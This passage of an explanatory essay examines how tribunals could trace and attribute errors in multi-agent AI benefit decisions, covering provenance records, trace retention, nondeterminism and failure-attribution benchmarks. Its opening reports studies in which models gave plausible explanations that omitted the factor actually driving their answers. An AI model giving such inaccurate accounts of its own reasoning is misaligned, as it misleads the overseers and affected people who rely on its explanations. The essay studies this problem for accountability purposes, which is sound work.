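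Other experiments are more encouraging. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions without planted hints, such as whether one place is further south than another and whether it is further north. They looked for contradictory answers that the models nonetheless justified. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. But this method catches only influences that lead to contradictions. The evaluation organisation METR also found in 2025 that models nearly always revealed a hint in their reasoning if it was too complicated to use without working through it. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to a long calculation than to a simple prejudice, which needs no working out.

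These were mostly artificial tests on models that are now old, so the percentages don't apply to an agent deciding benefit claims in late 2026. But the tests show that a convincing explanation can omit the factor that decided the case. For example, an agent's decision could depend on Maria's birthplace while its explanation mentions only her employment.

### What a tribunal can do with such text

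Courts routinely accept written reasons from officials, even though people also give tidy reasons for decisions they made on instinct. A tribunal can check those reasons by questioning the official and comparing the answers with emails from the time, as the Robodebt commission did. Questioning an agent is a weaker check, because its answers are doubtful in the same way as the reasons it first gave.

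In merits review, it doesn't matter much whether the agent's account of its own thinking was true. The tribunal can treat the agent's reasons as it would a lawyer's argument and check each factual statement against the source.

Judicial review is harder, because a court may need to know whether the decision relied on something the law forbids. That the agent didn't mention Maria's birthplace is weak evidence that birthplace played no part. Running her file many times with only the birthplace changed would be a better test. If the agent ended the grant in 70 of 100 runs with a foreign birthplace and in 40 of 100 with a domestic one, the difference would be far too large to attribute to chance, whatever reasons the agent gave. The test would need the same version of the agent and the same inputs, which the agency may not have kept.

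English courts are cautious about reasons that an agency first gives after someone challenges its decision, because the agency may be defending the result instead of explaining it. They have good grounds to be at least as cautious about an explanation that an AI agent generates for the hearing. If an official adopts that explanation as the agency's own reasons, the agency has to defend it, but it may still be an inaccurate account of what the agent did.

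The adequate letter to Maria avoids most of this difficulty, because the agency can fill in the register, the score, the fields compared and the rule from records made at the time, without asking any agent to explain its actions.

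## What records let a decision be traced through the chain?

To write Maria Silva an adequate letter, the agency has to know which payroll entry the matching agent found, which fields it compared and how confident it was in the match. The agency can know this only if those details were recorded while the chain was running. Computer scientists have developed standards for such records, but mostly for sharing data and finding software faults, and the usual settings leave out much of the information needed for an appeal.

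A provenance record shows which component produced each piece of information, from what inputs, when and under what authority. A trace is a time-ordered log of what each agent in the chain received, did and passed on. An agency can build a provenance record from a trace only if the trace includes the inputs.

### Maria's case as a provenance record

The best-known standard for provenance is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a payroll entry or a letter. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or any running software, so the term covers more than AI agents.

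A PROV record relies mainly on four relations. An activity "used" an entity, and a new entity "wasGeneratedBy" an activity. One entity "wasDerivedFrom" another if the earlier one influenced it. An agent "actedOnBehalfOf" another agent, such as an employer. All four relations point backwards in time, so a reader can trace a result to its sources. In the running example in W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart and follows the record back to the company that drew the chart and the government dataset the company used.

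In slightly simplified PROV notation, the start of Maria's case looks like this:

```
entity(payroll_entry, [name="Maria Silva", employer="Northgate Bakery"])
entity(match, [confidence=0.72, compared="name, town"])
entity(message, [text="employed: yes"])
entity(finding, [text="ineligible"])
used(matching, payroll_entry)
wasGeneratedBy(match, matching)
wasDerivedFrom(message, match)
used(eligibility_check, message)
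wasGeneratedBy(finding, eligibility_check)
wasAssociatedWith(matching, matching_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(matching_agent, grant_agency)
```

The 0.72 confidence score belongs to the match. The message came from the match but doesn't include the score, and the eligibility check used only the message. A reviewer working backwards from the finding can see that the score was lost at the first handoff, before the eligibility agent acted. A full record would also include times, Maria's own file, the letter and the official's approval.

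However, PROV does not require a confidence score. A record without one would still be valid and would not show the loss. The record also does not show that the match was wrong, since a correct match would produce the same eleven lines, so the reviewer still has to compare the two birth dates.

Derivation is harder to record for AI agents than for older software. W3C points out that using something doesn't always mean deriving the result from it, since a painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas. Under PROV, whoever makes the record decides when a derivation exists. If an agent reads 40 documents and writes one sentence about Maria, the software can record that the agent used all 40, but may have no reliable way to tell which ones affected the sentence.

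PROV also defines responsibility more loosely than the law does. A PROV record can list software as responsible for an activity, although software can't be answerable. When one agent acts for another, the definition says that the one it acts for "retains some responsibility for the outcome". This fits the grant agency well enough, but a court would still have to decide whether the agency had the power to act.

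### What a trace leaves out by default

Developers usually monitor agents with traces made up of spans. A span records one operation, such as a call to a model or a database search, with its start and end times and the larger operation it belongs to. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, is developing common names for what spans contain. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, the model it requested and the data source it used. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, advises giving each agent its own name and having the agent that makes a handoff record it. The trace would then show Maria's three agents separately, with the handoffs between them.

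But the content of the handoffs would be missing unless somebody had turned on recording for it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells developers not to capture instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they can be sensitive and expensive to store. Recording the terms an agent sends to a tool and the results it gets back is also optional. With the default settings, Maria's trace might show that the matching agent searched the payroll register at 9.14 and that the search took half a second without an error. It would not contain the name the agent searched for, the entry it found or the 0.72.

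This is a reasonable default for an engineer who wants to know why a website is slow. That engineer may also keep only a sample of traces. If the grant agency kept one trace in 100, it would have none for 99% of the people who might appeal. An agency that makes decisions about people should keep every trace and turn on content recording. For systems in everyday use, OpenTelemetry suggests storing sensitive content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the trace.

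The conventions are still changing, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they had no official release as of 21 August. Wang also notes that spans don't show a model's private reasoning or any step the software wasn't set up to record. If a supplier runs the matching agent on its own servers, the grant agency might see only its request and the reply "employed: yes".

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, combine this kind of logging with provenance. They add AI agents, tool runs, model calls, prompts and responses to PROV, so that one record connects an agent's outputs to the ordinary data and software around it. They want the record to show, among other things, where wrong data originated and which agents' decisions it passed through, which is what Maria's reviewer would ask.

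The evidence that this approach works is preliminary. The test case was a metal 3D printing process, in which an agent's decision about one layer affects the next. The live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The first version recorded only an identifier and a name for each agent, although the design allows for version details too. A benefits chain would also need to record legal rules and human approvals.

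### Identity and signed delegation

A trace may show that "matching_agent" searched the register, but any program could use that name. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger link between an agent and the person it acts for. It builds on the protocols that already let people sign in to one service with an account from another. One digital token identifies the person, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token signed by the person connects them. The delegation token can limit what the agent may do, and it should expire or be revocable.

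For example, a manager at the grant agency could sign a token that lets the matching agent read the payroll register until 31 March. The register could check the signature before granting access. Years later, a reviewer could tell whose key had authorised the search and with what limits.

The signature would not prove that the manager had the legal power to authorise the search, that searching for Maria was necessary, or that the agent picked the right person. It would not even prove that the manager had read the token before signing. South and colleagues warn that people who get too many permission requests start to grant them without proper review, much as Maria's official did.

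Ordinary software must also be able to enforce the limits. South and colleagues argue that plain-language instructions, such as "don't use sensitive data", are too ambiguous to rely on alone. Giving an agent access only to particular data fields is safer. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that when one agent in a chain passes permissions to another, cryptography can prevent the second from gaining more permissions than the first had. But if a model chooses which permissions to pass on, it can still choose badly within those limits.

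### What to keep when the decision is made

The agency has to save several things at the time, because it may be unable to reconstruct any of them later.

| What to keep | In Maria's case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The exact version that ran on 3 February | Whether an update explains a different result |
| Prompt | All the instructions and text each agent received | Whether the instructions told an agent to treat a possible match as certain |
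| Tool calls | The search terms and everything the register returned | Whether the agent could have checked a birth date |
| Data as read | A copy of the other woman's payroll entry | Whether the register was wrong or the agent misused it |
| Rule version | The rule on jobs and the cutoff for a match on that day | Whether the agency applied the right law |
| Approvals | Who approved, what was on the screen and for how long | Whether the official could have noticed the mistake |

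Copying the data matters because the payroll register changes. A link to the register would show the reviewer today's entries, and the bakery might have corrected its entry since February. W3C handles such changes by treating each version of something as a separate entity.

Records can also look complete but be wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed almost 3,000 runs of agents on invented financial cases. If the software couldn't find a valid decision in an agent's answer, it filled in a default, and the logs didn't distinguish defaults from real decisions. For Anthropic's models, the logs listed a randomness setting of zero that the software had never sent. When decisions changed between runs, the software rewrote the logs and left the tools' results blank, so some of the most interesting cases were missing information.

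Few agencies would have noticed the problems Khatchadourian reports. If "ineligible" were the default in Maria's chain, the log could show a finding that no agent had made. An agency should therefore try to reconstruct some decisions from its logs alone before relying on those logs in an appeal.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

If Maria appeals, rerunning the chain on her saved file may not reproduce the original decision, because the supplier may have changed the model. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and gives them a "fingerprint" to help them track changes to its system. A reviewer can use the fingerprint to detect a change, but not to restore the old version.

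The data may have changed too. Suppose the other Maria Silva leaves the bakery in April. If the agency reruns the case in May, the matching agent may find no job and the chain may continue the grant. That rerun wouldn't show that the agent had confused two people in February.

Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun like this from a controlled replay, in which the agent gets stored copies of the original responses. A replay is a fairer test, but it may not be able to continue if the agent makes a different request. If the agent originally searched only by name and now searches by name and birth date, there may be no stored response.

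A language model can give different answers even when the model and the data stay the same. It repeatedly estimates probabilities for the next token, a short piece of text, and usually picks one with some randomness. Developers can set a parameter called temperature to zero so that the model always picks the most likely token. This should produce the same text every time, but it often doesn't.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The tiny difference that results may change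 which token is most likely, and the rest of the text can then differ too. Maria's result could therefore depend slightly on how busy the server was.

*The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that a company sent 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that outputs also differed significantly when researchers changed the number or version of the processors, especially for models that reason at length before they answer.

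*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that reruns don't have to be identical, as long as they agree on whatever matters to the process. A reviewer would have no problem with eighty differently worded versions of a letter if they all ended Maria's grant for the same reason.

But decisions can vary as well. In one of Khatchadourian's tasks, agents had to escalate, dismiss or investigate a suspicious transaction. Among agents that used tools, the share of cases in which every run gave the same decision ranged from 68% to 100%, depending on the model. These were mostly 2025 models or older, and some ran at the supplier's default randomness setting. However, the hosted models had only three runs per case, which makes them look more consistent. An agent that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has a 73% chance of giving the same answer in all three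 runs, but only a 43% chance over eight runs.

Agents may also reach the same decision in different ways. On a task about faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, all three runs quarantined a record with a negative price, but only one called the tool that alerts a human. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that agents were fairly consistent about which tools they used and in what order (0.87 out of 1), but less consistent about the inputs they gave them (0.69). In Maria's case, a list of the tools used would not show whether an agent searched by name alone or by name and birth date, and only the second search would have saved her grant.

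*MemCode* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Across six runs of a system on 1,540 questions at temperature zero, the number of correct answers varied by only 13. But a stable total can hide changes in individual cases. If 50 people lost their grants on a rerun and 50 others gained them, the agency's totals would be the same.

Reruns probably vary the most in close cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these computing differences have little effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but a large effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A rerun will probably give the same result if an agent is almost certain that someone is ineligible, but it is less informative if the agent is undecided. People with close cases also have more reason to appeal.

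Thinking Machines describes how to make the order of calculation independent of the batch size, though the model runs more slowly. An agency that runs its own model could do this to make testing and appeals easier. The agent wouldn't become more accurate, and it could still confuse Maria with the same stranger every time, but a repeatable mistake is easier to prove, as it was in Robodebt.

### Six months of logs, years of debts

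Records can help in an appeal only if the agency still has them. Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws require something different. For benefits systems, these rules have been postponed to December 2027.

A six-month retention period gives a person time to lodge most appeals, but it often ends before the appeals are decided. The matching agent searched the register for Maria on 3 February, so the agency could delete that log in early August. If she asks for an internal review at the end of March and the agency takes four months to refuse, she will have only days to reach a tribunal before the agency can delete the log.

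Debts can take much longer to surface. Robodebt reached back about five years when it began, and the Dutch benefits office could also reclaim allowances from the previous five years. Someone asked to repay a five-year-old overpayment may need to show what the agency knew when it made the payment. If the agency kept its logs for only the six-month minimum, it could have deleted the relevant one four and a half years before the demand.

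The Act's reference to the system's purpose supports a longer period. A sensible rule would be to keep the record for as long as the agency can revise the decision or recover money because of it, and to stop deletion once someone appeals. The agency would need to put the same rule in its supplier contracts, since suppliers may hold some of the logs. If the agency deletes the record early, it should not get the benefit of the doubt about what the record contained.

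### Privacy, cost and security

Longer retention creates a privacy problem. Maria's record would contain information about her disability and a copy of a stranger's payroll entry. The Dutch tax administration's blacklist also shows how a stored suspicion can affect later decisions about the same person. If other agents could search old traces, one might find the false statement "employed: yes" and end Maria's grant again after a tribunal had restored it.

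Data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, but an agency still needs the evidence for a decision that someone can challenge. It can reduce the privacy risk by copying only the entries an agent read and storing them where reviewers can open them but the agents can't. Keeping only a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, would protect privacy better, but as Khatchadourian notes, it can't show what changed. A reviewer would learn only that the payroll entry was different in February.

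Storage is probably the smaller part of the cost of keeping these records. An agency that makes a million decisions a year, with a 5-megabyte record for each, needs 5 terabytes a year, or 35 terabytes to keep records for seven years. That is a modest amount for a national agency, though scanned documents could make the records much larger. The agency would also have to pay people to secure the records and to find the right one when somebody appeals. It could save money by keeping less detail for minor matters, such as a change of address, than for decisions to end a grant.

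The security objection is serious, because the traces would combine data from several databases and make an attractive target. Somebody inside the agency might also alter a log after a complaint. In the Dutch scandal, parents said documents they had sent were missing from their court files. An agency could send a hash of each record to an independent auditor on the day of the decision, so that the auditor could detect any later change. But the auditor couldn't tell if the record had been false from the start.

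### The Model and System Dossier

Even a perfect record of Maria's case wouldn't show a court how often the matching agent joins the wrong people. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they rely on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would become part of the administrative record, which a court examines when it reviews what an agency did.

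The dossier would describe what the system does, whether a human reviews its outputs and whether the reviewer actually uses discretion. It would also cover the sources of the data, test results for different groups of people, known weaknesses, plans for monitoring and a log of changes. The agency would have to name the officials in charge and explain what a supplier had refused to disclose. Systems that affect people more would need fuller dossiers.

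If an update substantially changed how often the agency refused claims, which evidence counted or which groups lost out, a log entry would not be enough. The agency would also have to update the dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effect. Caputo reasons that such an update can amount to a change in the rule itself. These records would help someone whose claim failed under the old version but would have succeeded under the new one.

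In return, courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decisions was reasonable if the agency met the auditing standards, unless a challenger identified a specific flaw. This would give agencies a good reason to test their systems and spare judges from evaluating algorithms themselves. But a system can pass an audit on its average performance and still treat a few people very badly. Maria would need the record of her own case to find the flaw in it, so the dossier can't replace that record.

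Another risk is that each agent gets its own dossier. The matching agent's dossier could accurately show that its scores are well calibrated, and the eligibility agent's could accurately show that it almost always applies the rule correctly, but neither dossier would show that the first handoff leaves out the score. To avoid this, an agency would have to treat the whole chain as one system and test it from the payroll register to the letter.

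## Can the agent that caused the error be identified?

Even if the agency handling Maria Silva's case has kept a complete record, somebody has to read it and work out where the case went wrong. Computer scientists call this failure attribution: identifying the agent and the step that caused a multi-agent system to fail. The agency needs the answer to repair the chain, and may also want it for a dispute with a supplier. Reading these records by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using AI models. The models have improved a lot since 2025, but in most tests they still pick the wrong step more often than the right one.

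### Two definitions of the failing step

The standard definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They imagine replacing one mistaken action in a failed run with a correct one. The earlier steps stay as they were, and the later steps adjust to the correction. Let τ be the original run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. If τ′ is the run after correcting agent i's mistake at step t, that mistake is decisive when

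Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

The decisive error is the earliest mistake (the one with the smallest t) whose correction would have turned failure into success.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for a point of no return instead. Their failure step is the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

t* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation after step t fails.

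An early mistake doesn't make failure inevitable if a later agent has the job of catching it. When one agent invents a fact and a verifying agent doesn't catch it, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the verifier.

The two definitions can lead to different agents in Maria's chain. Suppose the agency replaces the official with a checking agent, which is given Maria's file and the payroll entry and told to compare the birth dates. The matching agent links her to the other Maria Silva, the checking agent misses the different birth dates, and the letter goes out. The matching agent made the decisive error, because nothing had gone wrong earlier and a correct search would have saved the grant. But the point of no return is the checking agent's mistake, because the chain could still have recovered until then.

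An agency should probably want both answers. If it repairs only the checking agent, the matching agent will keep producing false links, and some will get past any check. If it repairs only the matching agent, it will keep a check that doesn't work.

The official was the last check in the original chain and could override the decision, but saw only the letter. Locating the failure there would repeat the problem of the moral crumple zone. Arguably, the official had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake, so failure became inevitable when the first handoff left out the score. The answer depends on which ways the chain could have continued count as feasible, and on where the chain ends. If the chain includes Maria's appeal, failure isn't inevitable until the tribunal rejects it.

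### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, which were trying to answer questions that required searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. Of the 184 runs, 126 come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled, and their logs have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have up to 130 steps.

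Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure, which took about 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and discussed those cases until they agreed.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to find the same agents and steps. When they showed it the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time, the best result of any method, but found the right step only about 9% of the time, which is worse than the roughly 12% expected from guessing. When they showed it the log one step at a time, it found the right step 14.2% of the time, the best result for steps, but was much worse at naming the agent.

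### Asking a model to judge the log

The simplest methods give a model the log and ask which agent made the decisive mistake. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions. In the first, the model reads the whole log and answers once. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. In the third, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then splits that half in the same way, until one step remains.

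Stronger models have made this approach much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on part of Who&When. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of short logs and 25% to 39% of long ones. Their ranking is unreliable because the samples are small. The percentages imply only 28 long logs, and the best model got four more of them right than the worst.

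The same researchers found that a model may contain more information about the failure than its answer shows. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small open models. For one of these, Qwen 7B, the classifier located the failing step in 48% of short logs, compared with 14% for the best way of asking the model. The comparison favours the classifier somewhat, because it had learned from labelled examples. The classifier also gives no reasons that a person could check, which would limit its use in an appeal.

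Another improvement is to make the model read again. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) describes instructions that tell the model to treat its first answer as provisional. On the second pass, the model reconsiders each candidate separately and looks for any it missed. On the third, it must quote evidence on whether a later step fixed each mistake and whether an unbroken causal path leads from that mistake to the failure. It may then change its answer only to an earlier cause, and only if it supports the change with an exact quotation.

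### Following the error through the chain

A trace lists steps in the order they happened, but a step may depend on something that happened much earlier. Several methods therefore first draw a graph of which steps used which outputs.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) attributes an error to a step if its inputs were valid and its output was wrong. If the inputs were already wrong, the search moves upstream. The method also discards errors that a later step corrected. In Maria's case, the search would start with the letter, pass over the letter and eligibility agents because their inputs were already wrong, and stop at the matching agent, which wrongly joined two genuine records. Without this search, a reader might blame the letter agent, because the false statement is easiest to see in the letter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error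 confuses where an error was detected with what caused it.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about what goes into the graph. It connects two steps only if one came before the other, was necessary for it, and was enough to cause it. A model judges the last two conditions, then writes a corrected version of the run and estimates how much closer each correction brings the outcome to the right answer.

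One of their examples resembles Maria's case. A system had to find the character missing from a short computer program. At step 8, a web agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language. At step 9, the coordinating agent passed them on without checking them, and at step 12 a third agent made up an answer. Wang and colleagues place the decisive error at step 12, because correcting either earlier step would have helped but not fully solved the problem. An agency with a similar failure might still prefer to start with the incomplete search.

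Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, add a model of how errors spread. Their method works backwards from the final failure to find the steps that fed into it. It then goes forwards through those steps and marks where an error first appears and where agents pass it on, change it or correct it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress. These searches produce up to four candidates, and a model judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. Without the part of the method that follows the error, accuracy on the long logs fell from 33% to under 2%.

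In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) use the handoffs between agents to decide what the model should read. They start with the agent that produced the final result and trace its material back through assignments, mentions of other agents, and numbers or phrases that recur in different steps. The model gets detailed records of the connected steps and a brief outline of the rest, which makes the analysis cheaper and more accurate. But if a system hasn't recorded a handoff, the search may miss the step that caused the error.

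### Testing a correction by replay

In the corrections described so far, a model predicts what would have happened. In counterfactual replay, researchers instead change one step and run the system again.

Chen and colleagues use a model to identify up to three steps that may have caused the failure, and what each should have produced. They then replay the run up to each of these steps, change the step's input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and watch the next three steps. They stop there partly because random variation accumulates, and partly because many failures come from the design of the whole system, which correcting one step may not fix. The test therefore shows whether a correction improves the next three steps, but not whether it would have prevented the failure.

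In Maria's case, the agency could give the matching agent both birth dates and rerun the rest of the chain, which is short enough to run to the end. Because agents can vary from run to run, it should run the chain many times with the dates and many times without them. If the chain ended her grant in 95 of 100 runs without the dates but only 5 of 100 with them, the missing dates almost certainly caused her to lose it. This would be better evidence than a model's opinion of the trace, but it would not establish whether the agent should have asked for the dates or the agency should have supplied them.

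Replay only modestly increased the share of steps that Chen and colleagues identified correctly, from 30% to 33%. The benefit probably depends on the right step already being among the candidates.

### Accuracy in late 2026

The table compares the first Who&When results with some of the best from 2026. In tests marked "yes", the model had the correct answer to the original task while it looked for the mistake.

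| Source | Test | Correct answer supplied? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best of three methods | Who&When, average | In half the tests | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, with replay | 220 full traces | Yes | 67% | 33% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, short logs | No | 67% | 50% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, long logs | No | 74% | 33% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When, short logs | Yes | 66–71% | 52–55% |
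| Luo and colleagues | Who&When, long logs | Yes | 62–66% | 28–33% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA | No | 52% | 22–24% |

In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) present a newer and harder benchmark of 1,140 human-labelled failed runs. The decisive error typically comes 48 steps before the end of the run. The best existing method they tested found the exact step in 13% of runs, and their own method found it in 24%.

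Small differences between papers don't mean much, because the results depend heavily on the model and the set-up. Liao and colleagues got 50% on the short logs with GPT-4o but about 40% with three other models. They also quote a published score of 29% on the long logs for the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*. When Luo and colleagues ran that method with two other models, it scored 10% to 14%, even though they supplied the correct answers.

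Some apparent errors in identifying faulty steps may be reasonable disagreements with the labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was fine to start by writing code. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. It recommends asking several models from different companies and ranking steps by how many of the answers mention them.

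This is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but it doesn't make the tools better for settling a dispute. If experts disagree about which step was faulty, an agency and its supplier will too, and each can hire an expert who supports its side.

### What full traces add

The Who&When dataset records what the agents wrote but mostly leaves out the inputs they received. Chen and colleagues judged that this makes at least 21% of the failures in the dataset impossible to attribute reliably, so they collected traces that include inputs, outputs, each agent's instructions and the design of the system.

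With this fuller record, a model that could look up individual steps identified the right agent in 66% of failures and the right step in 30%. With outputs alone, it identified the right agent in 54% and the right step in 17%. Removing only the inputs reduced its accuracy on steps to 19%, so the inputs account for most of the difference in step accuracy.

In Maria's case, the outputs would be the same whether or not the register had supplied a birth date, but the inputs would show whether it had. If it had, the matching agent didn't use it. If it hadn't, the fault may lie with whoever designed the query.

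Longer traces are harder to analyse even when they are complete. In the original Who&When tests, accuracy at identifying the step with the error fell almost to zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps. Newer methods have improved on this, but on LongRCA, whose runs average 156 steps, Luo and colleagues' method still missed the labelled error by about 35 steps on average. Only about a third of its guesses were within five steps.

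The model was also worse at finding early errors. In the Magentic-One runs that Chen and colleagues collected, it found 52% of the failures in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. This is discouraging for public decisions, because a false match or a misread document at the start can affect every later step. Maria's chain has only a few steps, but a disability claim could require agents to read dozens of medical documents, each of which might add several steps to the trace.

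### The error rate a tribunal would accept

On Who&When as a whole, Luo and colleagues' method names the right agent in 65% to 70% of failures and the right step in 45% to 47%. At that accuracy, a tribunal that relied on it would blame the wrong agent in about a third of cases and the wrong step in more than half. On LongRCA, the method is wrong about the agent in nearly half of cases and about the step in more than three-quarters.

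Maria lost her grant because of a match that had a 28% chance of being wrong. On these figures, a finding that a particular agent was to blame would be less reliable than that match.

The 65% figure is an average over many failures, so it may not be enough for a supplier's opponent to show that a claim is more likely than not, the standard civil courts often use. The chance of being right in one case could be far lower, for instance if the error came early in a long run. A court would need to know how the tool performs on cases like the one before it, and these benchmarks contain no benefit decisions. A short chain with fixed roles might be much easier to analyse than a team of agents searching the web.

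The benchmarks also make the task easier, because every run in them has failed and the model is often given the correct answer. In an appeal, the parties may disagree about whether the decision was wrong. Without the correct answer, the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' replay method fell from 33% to 28% for identifying the faulty step and from 67% to 61% for identifying the responsible agent. It therefore makes sense for a tribunal to decide first whether Maria has a job, so that anyone looking for the faulty step can use that finding as the correct answer.

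The tools are more useful for suggesting what to check. An official can compare two people's birth dates in a minute to see whether the matching agent confused them, so the tool's average accuracy hardly matters in that case. Checking whether an agent misunderstood a 40-page medical report takes much longer. Wang and colleagues describe their method as a diagnostic aid, not an automated mechanism for judgment or accountability, and recommend caution when the stakes are high.

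An agency can also use imperfect findings to look for patterns. Suppose that of 1,000 wrongly ended grants, the matching agent caused 600, the eligibility agent 250 and the letter agent 150. A tool that is right two-thirds of the time, and divides its mistakes evenly between the other two agents, would attribute about 467 cases to the matching agent, 292 to the eligibility agent and 242 to the letter agent. The matching agent still comes first, although the tool understates its share. In the original Who&When study, all three methods correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures in the hand-built system. But if the tool mostly chose the letter agent when it was wrong, because the false statement appears in the letter, it could attribute almost as many cases to that agent as to the matching agent.

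### When the correct answer is a legal question

Finding a decisive error requires knowing what the correct action would have been. Benchmark questions usually have factual answers, but the correct action in a public decision may depend on a disputed rule.

Suppose an AI agent had demanded the entire allowance back from a Dutch family that had paid 300 euros too little for childcare. That would have been correct under the highest administrative court's reading of the law in 2018 but a mistake after October 2019, even though the agent's trace would have been the same.

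Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, measured a related effect in a system for investigating accidents among robots and AI agents. The system assesses separately whether an agent helped cause the harm and whether it breached a duty. When they changed the standard of duty but kept the causal facts the same, the finding on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. A finding of fault is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know which duty was applied. Du and Chen intend their results to inform legal judgment, which still has to determine what the duty was.

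Most benchmarks also assume that each failure has a single culprit, but several contributors may share responsibility for a harmful decision, and sometimes nobody is responsible. Du and Chen simulated 300 accidents that nobody had caused and asked a language model who was responsible. It named someone every time, even though the instructions allowed it to answer "NONE". The model was fairly old, and newer ones may be more likely to give that answer. An agency should test for this error before using such a tool, by including correct decisions and pure accidents among the test cases.

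### Causes outside the trace

The person or rule most responsible may not appear in the trace. Months before the matching agent searched for Maria, somebody set the confidence cutoff for accepting matches at 0.72. Her trace might record the cutoff, but it would not show who chose it, what alternatives they considered or whether anyone objected. A model that has to pick a step would probably pick the matching agent's, even if the agent worked exactly as its designers intended.

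The Australian jobseeker system, which kept applying an old law, would be a hard case for the same reason. Every step in a trace of one cancellation would follow its instructions, and correcting the fault would mean changing the system rather than a single step.

An error in a database creates a similar difficulty. If the payroll register wrongly listed Maria as an employee, a matching agent that copied the entry would have made no obvious mistake. Replaying the case with a corrected entry could show that the error affected the decision. But someone would first have to suspect the entry was wrong and check with the employer, because the trace would contain only the false entry.

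Du and Chen state that their method assumes all influence between the participants passes through the recorded channel. If some doesn't, the method can't clear everyone who deserves it. Public agencies rarely work that way. A manager might tell officials in a meeting to approve more cases per hour, and a supplier might change an agent's instructions after a phone call. To find causes like these, an investigator would have to question people and read their emails, as the Robodebt commission did.

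## How should responsibility be shared among several contributors?

Finding the step where Maria Silva's case went wrong does not tell us how to divide responsibility among the people and components that contributed. Computer scientists have devised ways to measure how much each contributor affected the outcome, and philosophers have argued for decades about whom to blame for what a large organisation does. Both help, but neither settles who should answer to Maria.

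### When "but for" gives the wrong answer

Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened without a particular act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in claims for compensation. Under this test, Maria's false match counts as a cause of her losing her grant, because she would have kept the grant without it.

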